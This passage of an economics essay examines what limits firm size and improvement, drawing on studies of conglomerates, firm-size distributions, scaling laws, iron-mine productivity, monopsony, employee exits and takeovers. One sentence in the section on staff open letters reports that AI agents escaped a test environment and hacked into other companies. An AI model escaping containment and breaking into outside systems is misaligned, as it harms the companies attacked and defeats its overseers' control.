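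But firms can copy some things, such as the routines that consultants taught to the Indian textile firms. A hotel chain can open its hundredth hotel using the same manual as its tenth. Judgment and motivation seem much harder to copy. American car makers left their showrooms to independent franchised dealers, partly because valuing a customer's old car takes skill. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, thought managers in large firms lacked the skill to trade well. Williamson attributed this to incentives, because an employee who strikes a good bargain may not keep the gain.

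Branwen also suggests that, leaving aside new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago. He offers no measurement for this, and leaving technology aside may exclude much of what firms have learned. His claim about copying can be right even if this one is wrong, but it depends on the staff being human. *What fully automated firms will look like* builds on his argument to predict that firms staffed by AI could copy whole teams.

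### Are conglomerates worth less than their parts?

If selective intervention worked, a company with several unrelated businesses should be worth at least as much as those businesses would be separately. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek tested this in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995). They estimated the value of each business a diversified American company owned, using the prices investors paid for firms that operated only in that industry. They then compared the total of these estimates with the company's actual market value. On average, the diversified companies were worth less than the total, a gap known as the diversification discount.

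Suppose a company owns a ferry line with a profit of $20 million and a paper mill with a profit of $10 million. If investors value independent ferry lines at ten times profit and independent paper mills at eight times, the two businesses should be worth $280 million. If the company's market value is only $250 million, the discount is about 11 percent.

Joining the two businesses may have destroyed $30 million, or the ferry line and the mill may have been mediocre to begin with, and their owners combined them because neither had good prospects alone. Belén Villalonga argued for the second kind of explanation in *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?* (2004). She compared diversifying firms with firms that had been similarly likely to diversify but had stayed in one business. With this comparison, she no longer found good evidence that diversification itself lowered value.

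Villalonga's reply seriously weakens the discount as evidence of an internal ceiling, but it does not show that selective intervention works. If a head office stepped in only when it helped, a conglomerate should be worth more than its parts. One worth exactly as much as its parts would fit Williamson's view that weaker incentives offset the gains from coordination. Managers also choose which businesses to combine and presumably avoid the worst combinations, so the companies we observe may make diversification look less costly than it would be for a firm that tried to buy everything. The comparison concerns variety more than size, since a giant company that makes only steel is not diversified.

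### Firm sizes follow a power law

In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), Robert Axtell used data on American firms of every size to show that firm size follows a power law. The number of firms with more than *s* employees is roughly proportional to 1/s^α, with α close to 1. Firms with more than 10,000 employees are therefore about a tenth as common as firms with more than 1,000, which are about a tenth as common as firms with more than 100. Firm sizes do not cluster around an average the way human heights do, and they have no typical maximum.

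The firm-size data are good evidence against a single size limit for all firms. If coordination problems stopped every firm from growing past 100,000 employees, we would expect many firms just below that number and none above it.

The power law in firm sizes is much weaker evidence against ceilings in general, because each firm may have its own ceiling. In Lucas's model, for example, the right spread of managerial talent would produce a power law even though every firm had reached its limit.

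A very high ceiling on firm size could also exist without leaving any trace in the data. Suppose a country has five million firms, and the expected number with more than *s* employees is 5,000,000/*s*. The expected number would be five for firms with more than a million employees, and 0.1 for firms with more than fifty million. There would probably be no firms above fifty million, whether or not anything prevented a firm from growing that large. The distribution is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show how fast the firms in it were improving.

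### West's growth equation

The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues approached growth through the way income and costs change with size. They began with animals and later applied the idea to cities and companies. In its simplest form, the equation is

dm/dt = a·m^b − c·m.

Here *m* is size, a·m^b is intake, and c·m is the amount needed to maintain what already exists. For a mammal, intake is energy from food. Maintenance needs are proportional to body size, but the energy supply rises only as body size to the power of 3/4, so *b* is 0.75.

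When *b* is below 1, income per unit of size falls as the animal grows, while maintenance per unit stays the same. Growth stops when the two are equal, at m = (a/c)^(1/(1−b)). If *a* is ten times *c* and *b* is 0.75, growth stops at a size of 10,000. If *b* is 0.85, it stops at about 4.6 million, so the final size depends heavily on the exponent.

When *b* equals 1 and *a* exceeds *c*, growth is exponential. When *b* is above 1, income per unit rises with size, and anything large enough to cover its costs grows faster and faster. If *b* is 1.15 and costs are small enough to ignore, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before, so size in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. According to West and his colleagues, *b* is above 1 for cities, because their income rises faster than their population.

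Companies differ from both animals and cities. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues, 2021) used the accounts of 31,553 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2018, and 3,160 listed in China between 1996 and 2020. It measured size by inflation-adjusted assets. Net income rose as assets to the power of 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China. An American company with ten times the assets of another therefore earned about seven times as much.

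It is tempting to conclude that companies, like mammals, must level off. *Scaling laws in global corporations as a benchmarking approach* (2022) gives the usual interpretation, that an exponent below 1 goes with growth toward a steady state. But the 0.85 is for net income, which is what remains after a company has paid its costs. Subtracting maintenance again would count it twice. If *A* is assets, *k* is a constant and borrowing stays in proportion to assets, as it roughly does in the United States, the equation becomes

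dA/dt = k·A^0.85.

The right-hand side of the equation never reaches zero, so the company never stops growing. In the solution, assets grow as time to the power of 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. Correcting for how borrowing changes with size lowers the exponent to about 5.8. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a maximum size.

Growth does slow with age, though. If assets grow as age to the power of 5.8, they double each time a company's age rises by about 13 percent. A company aged 20 on this curve doubles its assets in about two and a half years, but one aged 80 needs about ten. The average listed company seems to have had no fixed limit on its size, but also to have been far from explosive growth.

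A small error in the exponent would change this result considerably. If the exponent were 0.9 instead of 0.85, assets would grow as the tenth power of time, and if it were 1, they would grow exponentially. The researchers estimated it by pooling companies of different ages and industries, so part of the slope may reflect differences between companies rather than what happens to one company as it grows. Their main analysis also covers only companies with positive income. Leaving out small companies that lose money could make the remaining small ones look unusually profitable and push the exponent down, though the researchers say that including short-term losses barely changes it. They also used the equation to predict each company's later assets from its starting size, and the predictions were generally good.

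Some companies did not fit the curve, including Apple, which grew much faster, and American Plastics & Chemicals, which grew much more slowly. In the online comments on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, one reader complained that a "fundamental law" with so many exceptions is not fundamental, and another replied that nobody should expect a statistical regularity to fit every case. The second commenter is right about averages, but an exploding firm would be an extreme exception, and we cannot use a curve for the average company to determine whether such a firm is possible.

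The model also omits companies entering and leaving the market. Zhang and colleagues note that the market as a whole grew exponentially even though the average company did not, probably because new companies kept replacing old ones. Slowing growth in individual firms therefore did not slow the economy as a whole.

The researchers do not know why income rises more slowly than assets. Constraints inside companies could be the cause, just as the network of blood vessels that supplies the body produces the exponent for mammals. They think intense competition and the limited size of a large firm's market could also be responsible. The exponent would look the same whether the cause was internal or external.

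## Competition as a limit on size and a spur to improvement

Competitors can limit a firm's size by taking its customers, and they can speed up its improvement by exposing bad methods. A firm without rivals might therefore grow larger but improve more slowly.

### What happened to the giants of 1912

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall compared firms to trees in a forest and wrote that "sooner or later age tells on them all". By 1910 he had seen very large companies emerge and thought that they often stagnate but do not readily die. Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, tested this later view by following the world's hundred largest mining and manufacturing firms of 1912, ranked by stock-market value, to 1995. Because he chose the firms by their size in 1912, the list includes failures that most people have forgotten. The largest firm, U.S. Steel, had 221,025 workers.

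By 1995, 48 of the hundred firms had disappeared as independent companies, and only 19 were still among the hundred largest. The median firm ended at 0.4 times its 1912 size. Du Pont, Procter & Gamble and the company that became BP all grew more than sevenfold, which helped raise the average to between 1.0 and 1.4.

Hannah measured size relative to American stock prices, which rose about 6 percent a year while the dollar lost about 4 percent of its value each year. After inflation, stock prices rose almost fivefold between 1912 and 1995, so a firm whose relative size fell to 0.4 times its 1912 level was still worth about twice as much in real terms. Hannah's figures are therefore better evidence that giant firms lose some of their share of the economy than that they shrink.

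Competition was only part of the reason for the giants' decline. Rivals copied or improved on many of their advantages, but governments also nationalized some of the firms, and German companies lost foreign subsidiaries in both world wars. The economist George Stigler suggested that U.S. Steel gave up market share on purpose, because a dominant firm can sometimes earn more by keeping prices high while rivals slowly take its customers. Hannah doubts that this explains many cases. He found little sign of such a plan in the companies' histories, which mostly describe poor profits and managers trying to hide the problem.

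Even when rivals took customers from the giants, they may have been able to do so because the giants had stagnated. We cannot tell from Hannah's figures how much of the decline came from the giants' own failings and how much from their competitors' strength.

### When a merger counts as a death

Ordinary listed companies disappear much faster than Hannah's giants did. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found a half-life of about ten years, with estimates from seven to twelve depending on how they treated companies that were still alive when the period ended. With a half-life of ten years, about 500 of every 1,000 companies are left after ten years, 250 after twenty and 30 after fifty.

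The death rate hardly depended on a company's age. This is some evidence against the idea that organizations decay from within as they age, since decay would make old companies die faster than young ones. But a group's death rate can stay level even while each company in it becomes more fragile, because the weakest companies die early and the survivors were stronger to begin with.

This study counts a company as dead when it stops reporting sales, whatever the reason. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. A half-life of ten years means that about 7 percent of companies die each year. If only bankruptcies and liquidations counted, about half a percent would die each year, and the half-life would be more than a century. That half-life is probably too long, because another 43 percent of the deaths are recorded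 only as "other" or "unlisted", and some of those companies may have failed. *On the Mortality of Companies*, which studies 53 firms that belonged to Britain's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 but not in 2021, also counts takeovers as deaths. Those firms had lived for between 13 and 259 years.

The study counts a company as dead when another company buys it, which matters a great deal for the question of what kept organizations bounded. If one bakery chain buys another, the ovens, staff and recipes may all carry on inside a bigger company. High mortality among companies is therefore compatible with large firms taking over more and more of the economy.

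### Large firms' share has grown for a century

Large firms' share of the American economy has grown. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates from tax statistics that the top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018. The increase came mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale.

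The top 1 percent of corporations in the United States grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of corporations rose from about 463,000 to 5.8 million. The average member of the group held a smaller share of all corporate assets in 2010 than in 1930. To account for this, Kwon and colleagues also looked at fixed numbers of firms. The hundred largest manufacturers held around 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 percent by the 1970s, so the rise in concentration is real. But studies of only the twenty or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends, and nothing in these data suggests that a single firm was on its way to owning everything.

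Hannah's results fit this pattern. Relative to stock prices, the average firm in the top hundred of 1995 was 2.7 times as large as the average firm in the top hundred of 1912, but they were mostly different firms. Individual large firms have had a limited share of the economy and often a limited lifespan, while the share held by large firms as a group has risen for a century without an obvious limit.

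We cannot infer from this that competition weakened. When a national chain opens in a town with one hardware shop, concentration rises nationally while residents gain a choice. Kwon and colleagues say their data do not measure market power, and they found no long-run rise in profits as a share of sales. Their data also do not show whether firms were getting better at what they do.

### Slack in firms without rivals

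The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A monopolist can raise prices, but it can also relax and put up with waste that a firm with rivals could not afford. Harvey Leibenstein named this kind of waste X-inefficiency in 1966. It is the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce from the same inputs with known methods. If a protected factory makes 100 chairs a day with workers and machines that could make 150, its X-inefficiency is 50 chairs a day, whatever price it charges.

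It is hard to measure how much competition reduces this slack, because changes in competition usually come with other changes. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) describes one of the clearest cases, that of iron-ore mines in the United States and Canada. For almost a century, mines near the Great Lakes had been the only suppliers to the region's steel mills, because ore is cheap and heavy and the cost of shipping kept foreign producers out.

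Figures from 1994 show roughly how much shipping costs protected ore producers selling in Chicago from Brazilian competition. Brazilian ore sold in Europe for $38.03 a ton and cost $6.50 a ton to ship there, which left the seller $31.53. Shipping it to Chicago cost $24.35 a ton. A Brazilian mine therefore had no reason to sell in Chicago unless the price there was above $55.88, the $31.53 it could get by selling in Europe plus the $24.35 for shipping. That is 47 percent more than the price in Europe.

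Potential competition among the local mines did little to lower costs, because anyone who opened a new mine had to put it where the ore was and deal with the same union and local taxes. Inland Steel opened one in the late 1970s under essentially the same labor contract as everyone else.

In the early 1980s steel production collapsed in the United States and Europe. The price of Brazilian ore sold to Europe fell by more than a quarter, and Brazilian producers began to offer ore in Chicago. Their ore would have cost over 20 percent more there than local ore in the late 1970s, but now it cost over 20 percent less. Ore is only about a tenth of the cost of making steel, so the mines had almost no influence on the collapse, and the case is close to an experiment in suddenly removing a tariff.

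The mines' labor productivity hardly changed in the 1970s, then doubled between 1980 and 1987. In Canada, where the data are better, the mines also got nearly 60 percent more ore out of each unit of materials. The competitive threat from Brazil receded.

### How the mines doubled their productivity

Schmitz found that the usual explanations accounted for little of the gain. Closing the worst mines never explained more than 7 percent of it in Minnesota. Most of the mines that stayed open were producing about as much in the late 1980s as in 1980, so they had not just abandoned their poorer deposits. They introduced no major new technology, and investment relative to output was at a record low. The average skill of the workforce barely changed.

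He gives most of the credit to changes in work practices. Before the crisis, union rules barred machine operators from maintaining their own machines, even to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt. Repair workers were divided into nearly thirty job categories, and each could do only the jobs in his own. If a machine needed a welder and a pipefitter, one might have to wait for the other while the operator waited for both. These rules wasted labor, and they also wasted machine time and fuel because other equipment kept running during repairs.

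When the mines faced closure, many miners loosened these practices voluntarily, and new contracts changed others. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work there fell from more than half of all hours to about 28 percent. Another mine, Reserve, closed and then reopened in 1990 without a union. A few years later its productivity was four times its 1980 level, while none of the other mines had more than tripled theirs.

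Part of this argument relies on ruling out other explanations. Nobody recorded the voluntary changes, so Schmitz could not rank the unionized mines by how much their practices had changed and check whether the ranking matched their productivity. Still, the direct evidence from Minntac and Reserve makes it hard to believe that work practices were a minor factor.

Comparisons with other countries support the claim that competition set off the change. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, used the fact that steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Schmitz reports that productivity soared in countries whose mines came under heavy pressure and changed little in Australia and Brazil, which faced little or none.

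One Australian mine, Robe River, was an exception. New owners took over and abruptly abolished its restrictive work practices in July 1986, although the mine was not in crisis. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for short periods. Over the next five years, output rose by about 75 percent and labor productivity tripled. Evidently, determined owners can achieve what competition did in Minnesota. But no other Australian mine tried it for many years, which suggests few owners will start such a fight when they are already making money.

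The slack in these mines had also benefited the people there. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss 2013), a mathematical model of the case, describes the business and the unions as dividing the surplus between them before Brazilian competition arrived. Workers had plentiful, well-paid jobs, and the towns collected a tax of about 10 percent of the ore's value. In the Indian textile trial, the main obstacle to better methods was that owners did not know about them or did not believe in them, but people in the iron mines must have known that an operator could change a fuse. Competition took away the surplus that had paid for the old rules, and wages fell.

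The gain was large, but it leveled off. In Schmitz's figures for Minnesota, labor productivity was 121 percent above its 1980 level in 1987 and 120 percent above it in 1995. One reason may be that mines began adding limestone to their ore pellets, which improved the product but took more labor. Even so, the pattern looks much more like a one-time jump to a level that had been within reach for years than the start of accelerating improvement. Competition removed much of the X-inefficiency, and after that, further gains had to come from other sources.

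### Profit as a slow outer signal

Profits and losses can show a firm that something is wrong, but not what it is. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen asks readers to imagine running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The business makes millions of decisions about hiring, stock and advertising, and at the end it gets a single yes or no for all of them together. Learning much this way would take an enormous number of businesses and a very long time.

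Firms therefore rely on faster internal signals, such as budgets, sales targets and forecasts. These give managers detailed feedback within days or weeks, but they may measure the wrong thing. Branwen describes this as two loops, one inside the other. Planning happens quickly in the inner loop but can go badly wrong. The outer loop, which for a firm is profit and eventually bankruptcy, is slow and crude but measures something the firm cannot simply redefine.

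One of his examples is a team of programs that the AI company DeepMind trained to play a capture-the-flag video game. During each match, the programs earned points often enough to learn from them, but a program could earn many points and still lose. So after each set of matches, the system replaced the losing programs with altered copies of the winners and their schemes for awarding points. A scheme that rewarded the wrong behavior would eventually disappear.

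A parcel company could make the same kind of mistake by paying its drivers according to how many deliveries they make per hour. Drivers would start leaving parcels at the wrong doors, and the company's internal figures would improve. If customers could switch to another company, profits would fall and the managers would have to find out why. With no competitor, customers would complain but keep paying, and the pay scheme would look like a success. A firm that loses its rivals may therefore stop improving without realizing it, because its profits no longer depend much on how well it works.

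Branwen's account needs two changes to fit the evidence. In the video game, improvement came from replacing losers with copies of winners, which rarely works for firms because they are hard to copy. In the iron mines, almost all of the gain came from mines that survived and changed, so the threat of closure did more than actual closures. Rivals can speed up a firm's improvement even where selection between firms is weak, provided that the people in the firm see the danger while they can still do something about it.

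Bankruptcy is also a less reliable signal than Branwen's word "uncheatable" suggests. Texaco was under bankruptcy protection in 1987, yet it was the fifth-best performer among Hannah's hundred firms. Hannah treats it as an example of a company that got into financial trouble through bad luck or temporary mismanagement while its other abilities remained intact. Failing firms can also last a long time on what they have accumulated, and Branwen notes that a large retailer like Sears may take decades to die. Bankruptcy can eventually remove such firms, but it is too slow to be much help in running a good one.

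### Can monopoly profits pay for improvement?

Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known reply to the idea that competition makes firms improve. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that large firms with some power over prices were responsible for much of the rise in living standards. Research is expensive and risky, and a firm that barely covers its costs cannot pay for it. A firm also has little reason to invent something that its rivals will copy immediately. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for instance, paid for Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor.

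The iron mines improved by catching up with methods that people already knew, whereas Schumpeter was interested in new products and new methods. Monopoly could be bad for the first kind of improvement and good for the second. American steelmakers adopted much more new technology than the iron mines did in the 1980s, but their labor productivity rose only 63 percent, against 103 percent for the mines. Getting rid of slack raised productivity more than new machines did in that decade, but slack runs out, so new technology would probably matter more over a longer period.

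The reply also depends on what kind of monopoly a firm has. Schumpeter expected new products to keep destroying old monopolies, and thought this threat disciplined a firm even while it had no direct competitor. A 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow helps show why the threat matters. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year from a product and could replace it with a better one that would earn $12 million. The new product is worth only $2 million a year to the monopolist, because it destroys the profit from the old one. It is worth the full $12 million to an outsider who could take over the market. If such an outsider exists, the monopolist could lose its $10 million, so it has a strong reason to develop the product first. If the law keeps all outsiders away, the monopolist has only $2 million to gain and may well prefer the quiet life.

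The evidence is mixed. In an earlier draft of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that concentration rose most in the industries that invested most in research and information technology. Large firms may do more research, or research may make firms large, since a firm with more customers can spread the cost of an invention over more sales.

Hannah found, by contrast, that 47 percent of the British giants of 1912 were still in the world's top hundred in 1995, compared with 17 percent of the American ones. He suggests that the British firms may have lasted better because they had already proved themselves against foreign competitors under free trade, while high tariffs protected American firms. His 1912 list included only fifteen British firms, however, and he accepts that the difference could be due to chance.

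The mines are a small counterexample to Schumpeter's argument. They had decades of protection and a surplus that could have paid for research, but much of that surplus went to wages, jobs and local taxes, and their productivity was flat for the ten years before Brazilian competition arrived. Whether a protected firm spends its profits on improvement depends on who can claim them.

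## Workers and investors as checks on firms

Workers had a claim on the surplus in the iron mines, and investors have a claim on the profits of any company they own. Both can also limit what a firm does, because the firm needs their labor and money, which they can take elsewhere.

### The cost of hiring one more worker

A small workshop in a big city can usually hire another worker at the going wage. A firm that wants thousands more has to attract people who live farther away or prefer their current jobs, so it must offer higher pay. Economists call such an employer a monopsonist. The word dates from a 1933 book by Joan Robinson and literally means a single buyer, but a firm can be a monopsonist even when there are many other employers.

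Let *e* be the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. If the firm pays everyone in the same job the same wage, hiring one more person costs that person's wage plus a small raise for everyone already there. The raises add up to the wage divided by *e*. A firm that wants the most profit keeps hiring until the revenue from one more worker, called the marginal product, only just covers this cost:

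marginal product = wage × (1 + 1/e).

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people at $1,000 a week and *e* is 2. Hiring one more worker increases its workforce by 0.1 percent, so it has to raise everyone's pay by 0.05 percent, or 50 cents. The new worker gets $1,000.50, and the other thousand get a total of $500 more. The firm therefore spends about $1,500 a week to add a worker who is paid about $1,000, so it will turn away someone who would have brought in $1,400.

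This can limit a firm's size considerably. In the simplified version of Lucas's model, a manager twice as talented as another runs a firm 32 times larger, because she can hire as many people as she likes at a fixed wage. If she has to raise pay to attract them, her advantage is much smaller:

| *e* | Cost of one more worker at a $1,000 wage | Pay rise needed to double the workforce | Size of firm if the manager is twice as talented |
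|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1,667 | 59% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | $1,500 | 41% | 2.7 times |
| 5 | $1,200 | 15% | 5.7 times |
| No limit | $1,000 | 0% | 32 times |

Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies that estimate *e*. The median estimate was 1.9 and the mean was 3.0. One of the cleanest estimates, 2.15, comes from Mexico, where the federal government randomly varied the salaries it offered to new public servants. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, give a somewhat higher typical range of 2 to 6.

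The estimates vary partly because researchers wait different lengths of time before measuring how workers respond. In one study that Caldwell and colleagues describe, *e* was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run, since people take time to change jobs. According to the table, a firm that wants to double its staff quickly might have to raise pay by more than half, while one that can wait might manage with 15 percent. The need for workers therefore seems to limit how fast a firm grows more than how large it eventually gets.

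The estimates also depend on the method, which is more worrying. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, gathered 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. Those that measured how employment responds to pay had a median *e* of about 1.4, while those that measured how pay varies with employment implied an *e* of about 14. At 14, a firm could double its workforce by paying 5 percent more, so labor supply would hardly limit it.

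Recent German evidence also raises doubts about whether this limit constrains large firms. Diegmann, Müller and Schoefer (2026), in *Off the Labor Supply Curve*, found that larger workplaces usually pay more, but that this pattern disappears among workplaces of the same large firm. Such firms seem to pay more than they need to and to have people waiting for jobs. If so, they could grow without raising pay, and something else must be limiting their growth. Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, studied the high minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015. They found that the gap between marginal product and pay moved at most a quarter as much as the monopsony model predicts, although mismeasurement of the gap may partly explain this.

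Even where *e* is low, the limit applies only to growth by hiring, because a firm that buys a competitor gets staff who have already accepted their pay.

A low *e* also makes workers a weaker check on a firm's behavior. If *e* is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about a fifth of its workforce, and if *e* is 5 it loses about half. When workers rarely change employers, it is expensive for a firm to grow, but the firm can also treat its workers worse.

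### Leaving to found a rival

A few employees who leave with a firm's knowledge can do it more damage than a high wage bill. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, founded a semiconductor laboratory in California in 1955 with money from the industrialist Arnold Beckman. He was very good at recruiting young scientists but much worse at managing them. They also wanted to make silicon transistors, which they could sell soon, while he preferred the four-layer diode, which was more difficult to make.

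Eight of them asked Beckman to put someone else in charge. According to Hoefler, a journalist who wrote a history of the local industry in the early 1970s, Beckman was willing, but Shockley had a veto and used it. The eight resigned in September 1957. They raised $1.38 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company, and developed a line of transistors within five months (Laws 2017, *Fairchild Semiconductor*). By the end of 1961 their firm was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors.

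The Computer History Museum's *1956* recounts that Shockley kept working on the four-layer diode after the resignations and never made a profit, and that Beckman sold the business in 1960. The resignations limited the firm's size and probably its lifespan, but did not change its direction. They also did not slow the industry, since the eight who left could do at Fairchild what Shockley had not let them do.

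Fairchild then had the same trouble. Its first general manager left in 1959 with ten key people, and four of the eight founders left in 1961. Hoefler blames the parent company for being stingy with stock options and spending profits from California on poor acquisitions. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, the best known of the founders, left in 1968 to start Intel. The owner accepted that the company had to be run from California only after Noyce resigned, and he hired a new president from a competitor. The company changed course this time, but it never regained its earlier profitability.

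Employers can use the law to make leaving harder. Fairchild sued the firm that its first manager had founded, claiming he had stolen Fairchild's process manual. The new firm settled for $70,000 and promised not to use one manufacturing step, but the lawsuit weakened it, and its owners sold it in 1961. Contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor can also make leaving harder, and Azar and Marinescu report that these contracts reduce wages and movement between jobs.

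### Refusing together

Workers can also put pressure on a firm without leaving it. A strike stops production while the strikers keep their claim to their jobs, and it works best when the firm cannot replace them or sell from stock. Strikes are usually about pay and conditions, so they affect how a firm divides its income more than what it produces. Union resistance can fail, as it did at the Robe River mine.

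Disclosure needs far fewer people than collective action does. Employees of the blood-testing company Theranos told regulators and a newspaper reporter that its tests were unreliable, and the company closed in 2018. The employees had little bargaining power, but they gave evidence to outsiders who had the power to act.

Refusing to do a particular piece of work is harder, because a firm can replace one engineer who refuses but not a thousand. Each engineer would be safer if the others joined in, but may not know whether they will. Open letters can solve this problem. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military uses of AI. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging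 limits*).

The most successful staff letter of this kind came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they could leave without losing their income or their colleagues. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

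OpenAI returned to the course it had been on before the board acted. The employees' letter was not the only cause, since Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back. The employees had money at stake too, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. The board they defeated belonged to a nonprofit whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, so the staff used their power to remove a restraint on the company's management. Workers may be able to stop a firm, but they will often want it to grow, especially if they own some of it.

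In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research. They did not ask for a pause or threaten to resign.

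The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI among the signatories, so this was not a dispute between staff and management. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies responded warmly, while Meta declined to comment.

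It is hard to find a change of course that the letter caused. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the pause to a security breach in which OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. OpenAI disclosed the breach a week before the letter came out. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling on AI companies to slow down, and that other industry leaders joined him. The letter may have made this easier by showing how many people agreed, but Amodei had signed it himself and may well have written the essay anyway.

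The signatories explained that they had gone to the government because each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Resigning would do little about that pressure, because an engineer who leaves one AI company for another slows down the first and speeds up the second, as the eight did when they left Shockley. Employees can limit a single firm by resigning, but to limit the speed of a whole industry they would have to act at most of its firms at once, or persuade someone else to act.

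### Spare cash and takeovers

Fairchild's parent company spent the profits of a successful division on acquisitions while the division was short of money for new factories. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen explained why managers do this. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has paid for every project that earns more than its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders want this money, but managers would often rather spend it, because a bigger firm brings them more power and usually more pay.

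Suppose a company has $60 million of free cash flow every year and its investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere. If it pays the money out, that stream is worth $600 million. If the managers put each year's $60 million into new plants that earn 4 percent, each year's plants are worth only $24 million, and the stream is worth $240 million. The owners lose $360 million even though the company keeps growing.

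That loss also creates an opportunity for a bidder, who could pay the shareholders $150 million more than the market price, replace the managers, stop the building program and still come out well ahead. Jensen thought debt helped restrain managers even without a takeover, because a company can cut its dividend but risks bankruptcy if it stops paying interest. Buyers in the 1980s therefore often borrowed heavily against the company they were taking over.

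His main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s and left the companies with a great deal of cash. The companies kept exploring for oil when it was no longer profitable, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment. Takeovers, and the threat of them, later forced the industry to cut back.

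Investors also targeted conglomerates, probably because of the diversification discount. Beatrice began as a dairy company and came to own Avis car rental, Playtex and Tropicana juice, among other businesses. The investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts bought it in 1986, mostly with borrowed money, and sold it off in pieces. Many of the pieces went to companies already in the same business. Investors in the 1980s broke up some of the most varied firms in the economy, but they also made several specialized firms larger.

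This check therefore applies to growth that loses money for shareholders. If expansion is profitable, investors will lend a firm the money for it and complain if the firm grows too slowly.

Managers also found ways to protect themselves. Many companies adopted the "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires too many, shrinking the bidder's stake. A founder can go further and keep shares with extra votes. In a company with 1,000 shares, a founder who holds 91 shares with ten votes each has 910 votes and everyone else together has 909, so no bidder can take control unless the founder agrees to sell.

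Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, through shares that carry extra votes. In 2022 the share price fell sharply and investors publicly urged him to spend less on virtual reality. Meta cut 11,000 jobs that November but kept losing billions of dollars a year on virtual reality, which it could afford because its advertising business was so profitable. Founder control means that investors can't outvote the founder, and retained profits mean that the firm doesn't have to raise more money from them. A founder who has voting control but not enough profit still has to persuade somebody to finance the next expansion.

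### When a firm needs fewer people

Workers can constrain a firm only as long as it needs them. If machines let each worker produce twice as much, a firm can double its output without doubling its workforce, which would have meant paying everyone 41 percent more. A firm with fewer employees also has fewer people who could strike, or who might see something wrong and report it. Replacing staff with AI could therefore give whoever controls a firm a good deal of power.

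A firm's exposure to a walkout also depends on how hard its workers are to replace. Shockley's firm suffered badly from losing eight people, because nobody else could easily do their work. A company with twenty irreplaceable engineers may be more exposed than one with 20,000 clerks.

Twenty employees cost much less to retain than thousands. A firm with 10,000 employees and a profit of $1 billion would spend half of that profit if it paid each of them $50,000 to stay. It could give twenty engineers $5 million each for a tenth of its profit. Some would refuse the money on principle, but the firm might have only a handful of them to persuade.

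## Antitrust breakups and whether they bounded dominant firms

Investors have no reason to stop a profitable firm from taking over its market, but antitrust law is supposed to. The main antitrust statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. According to *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (Crandall and Winston, 2003), the government can win a monopolization case under the act only by proving that the firm has power over prices and output and that it gained this power through decisions meant mainly to exclude competitors.

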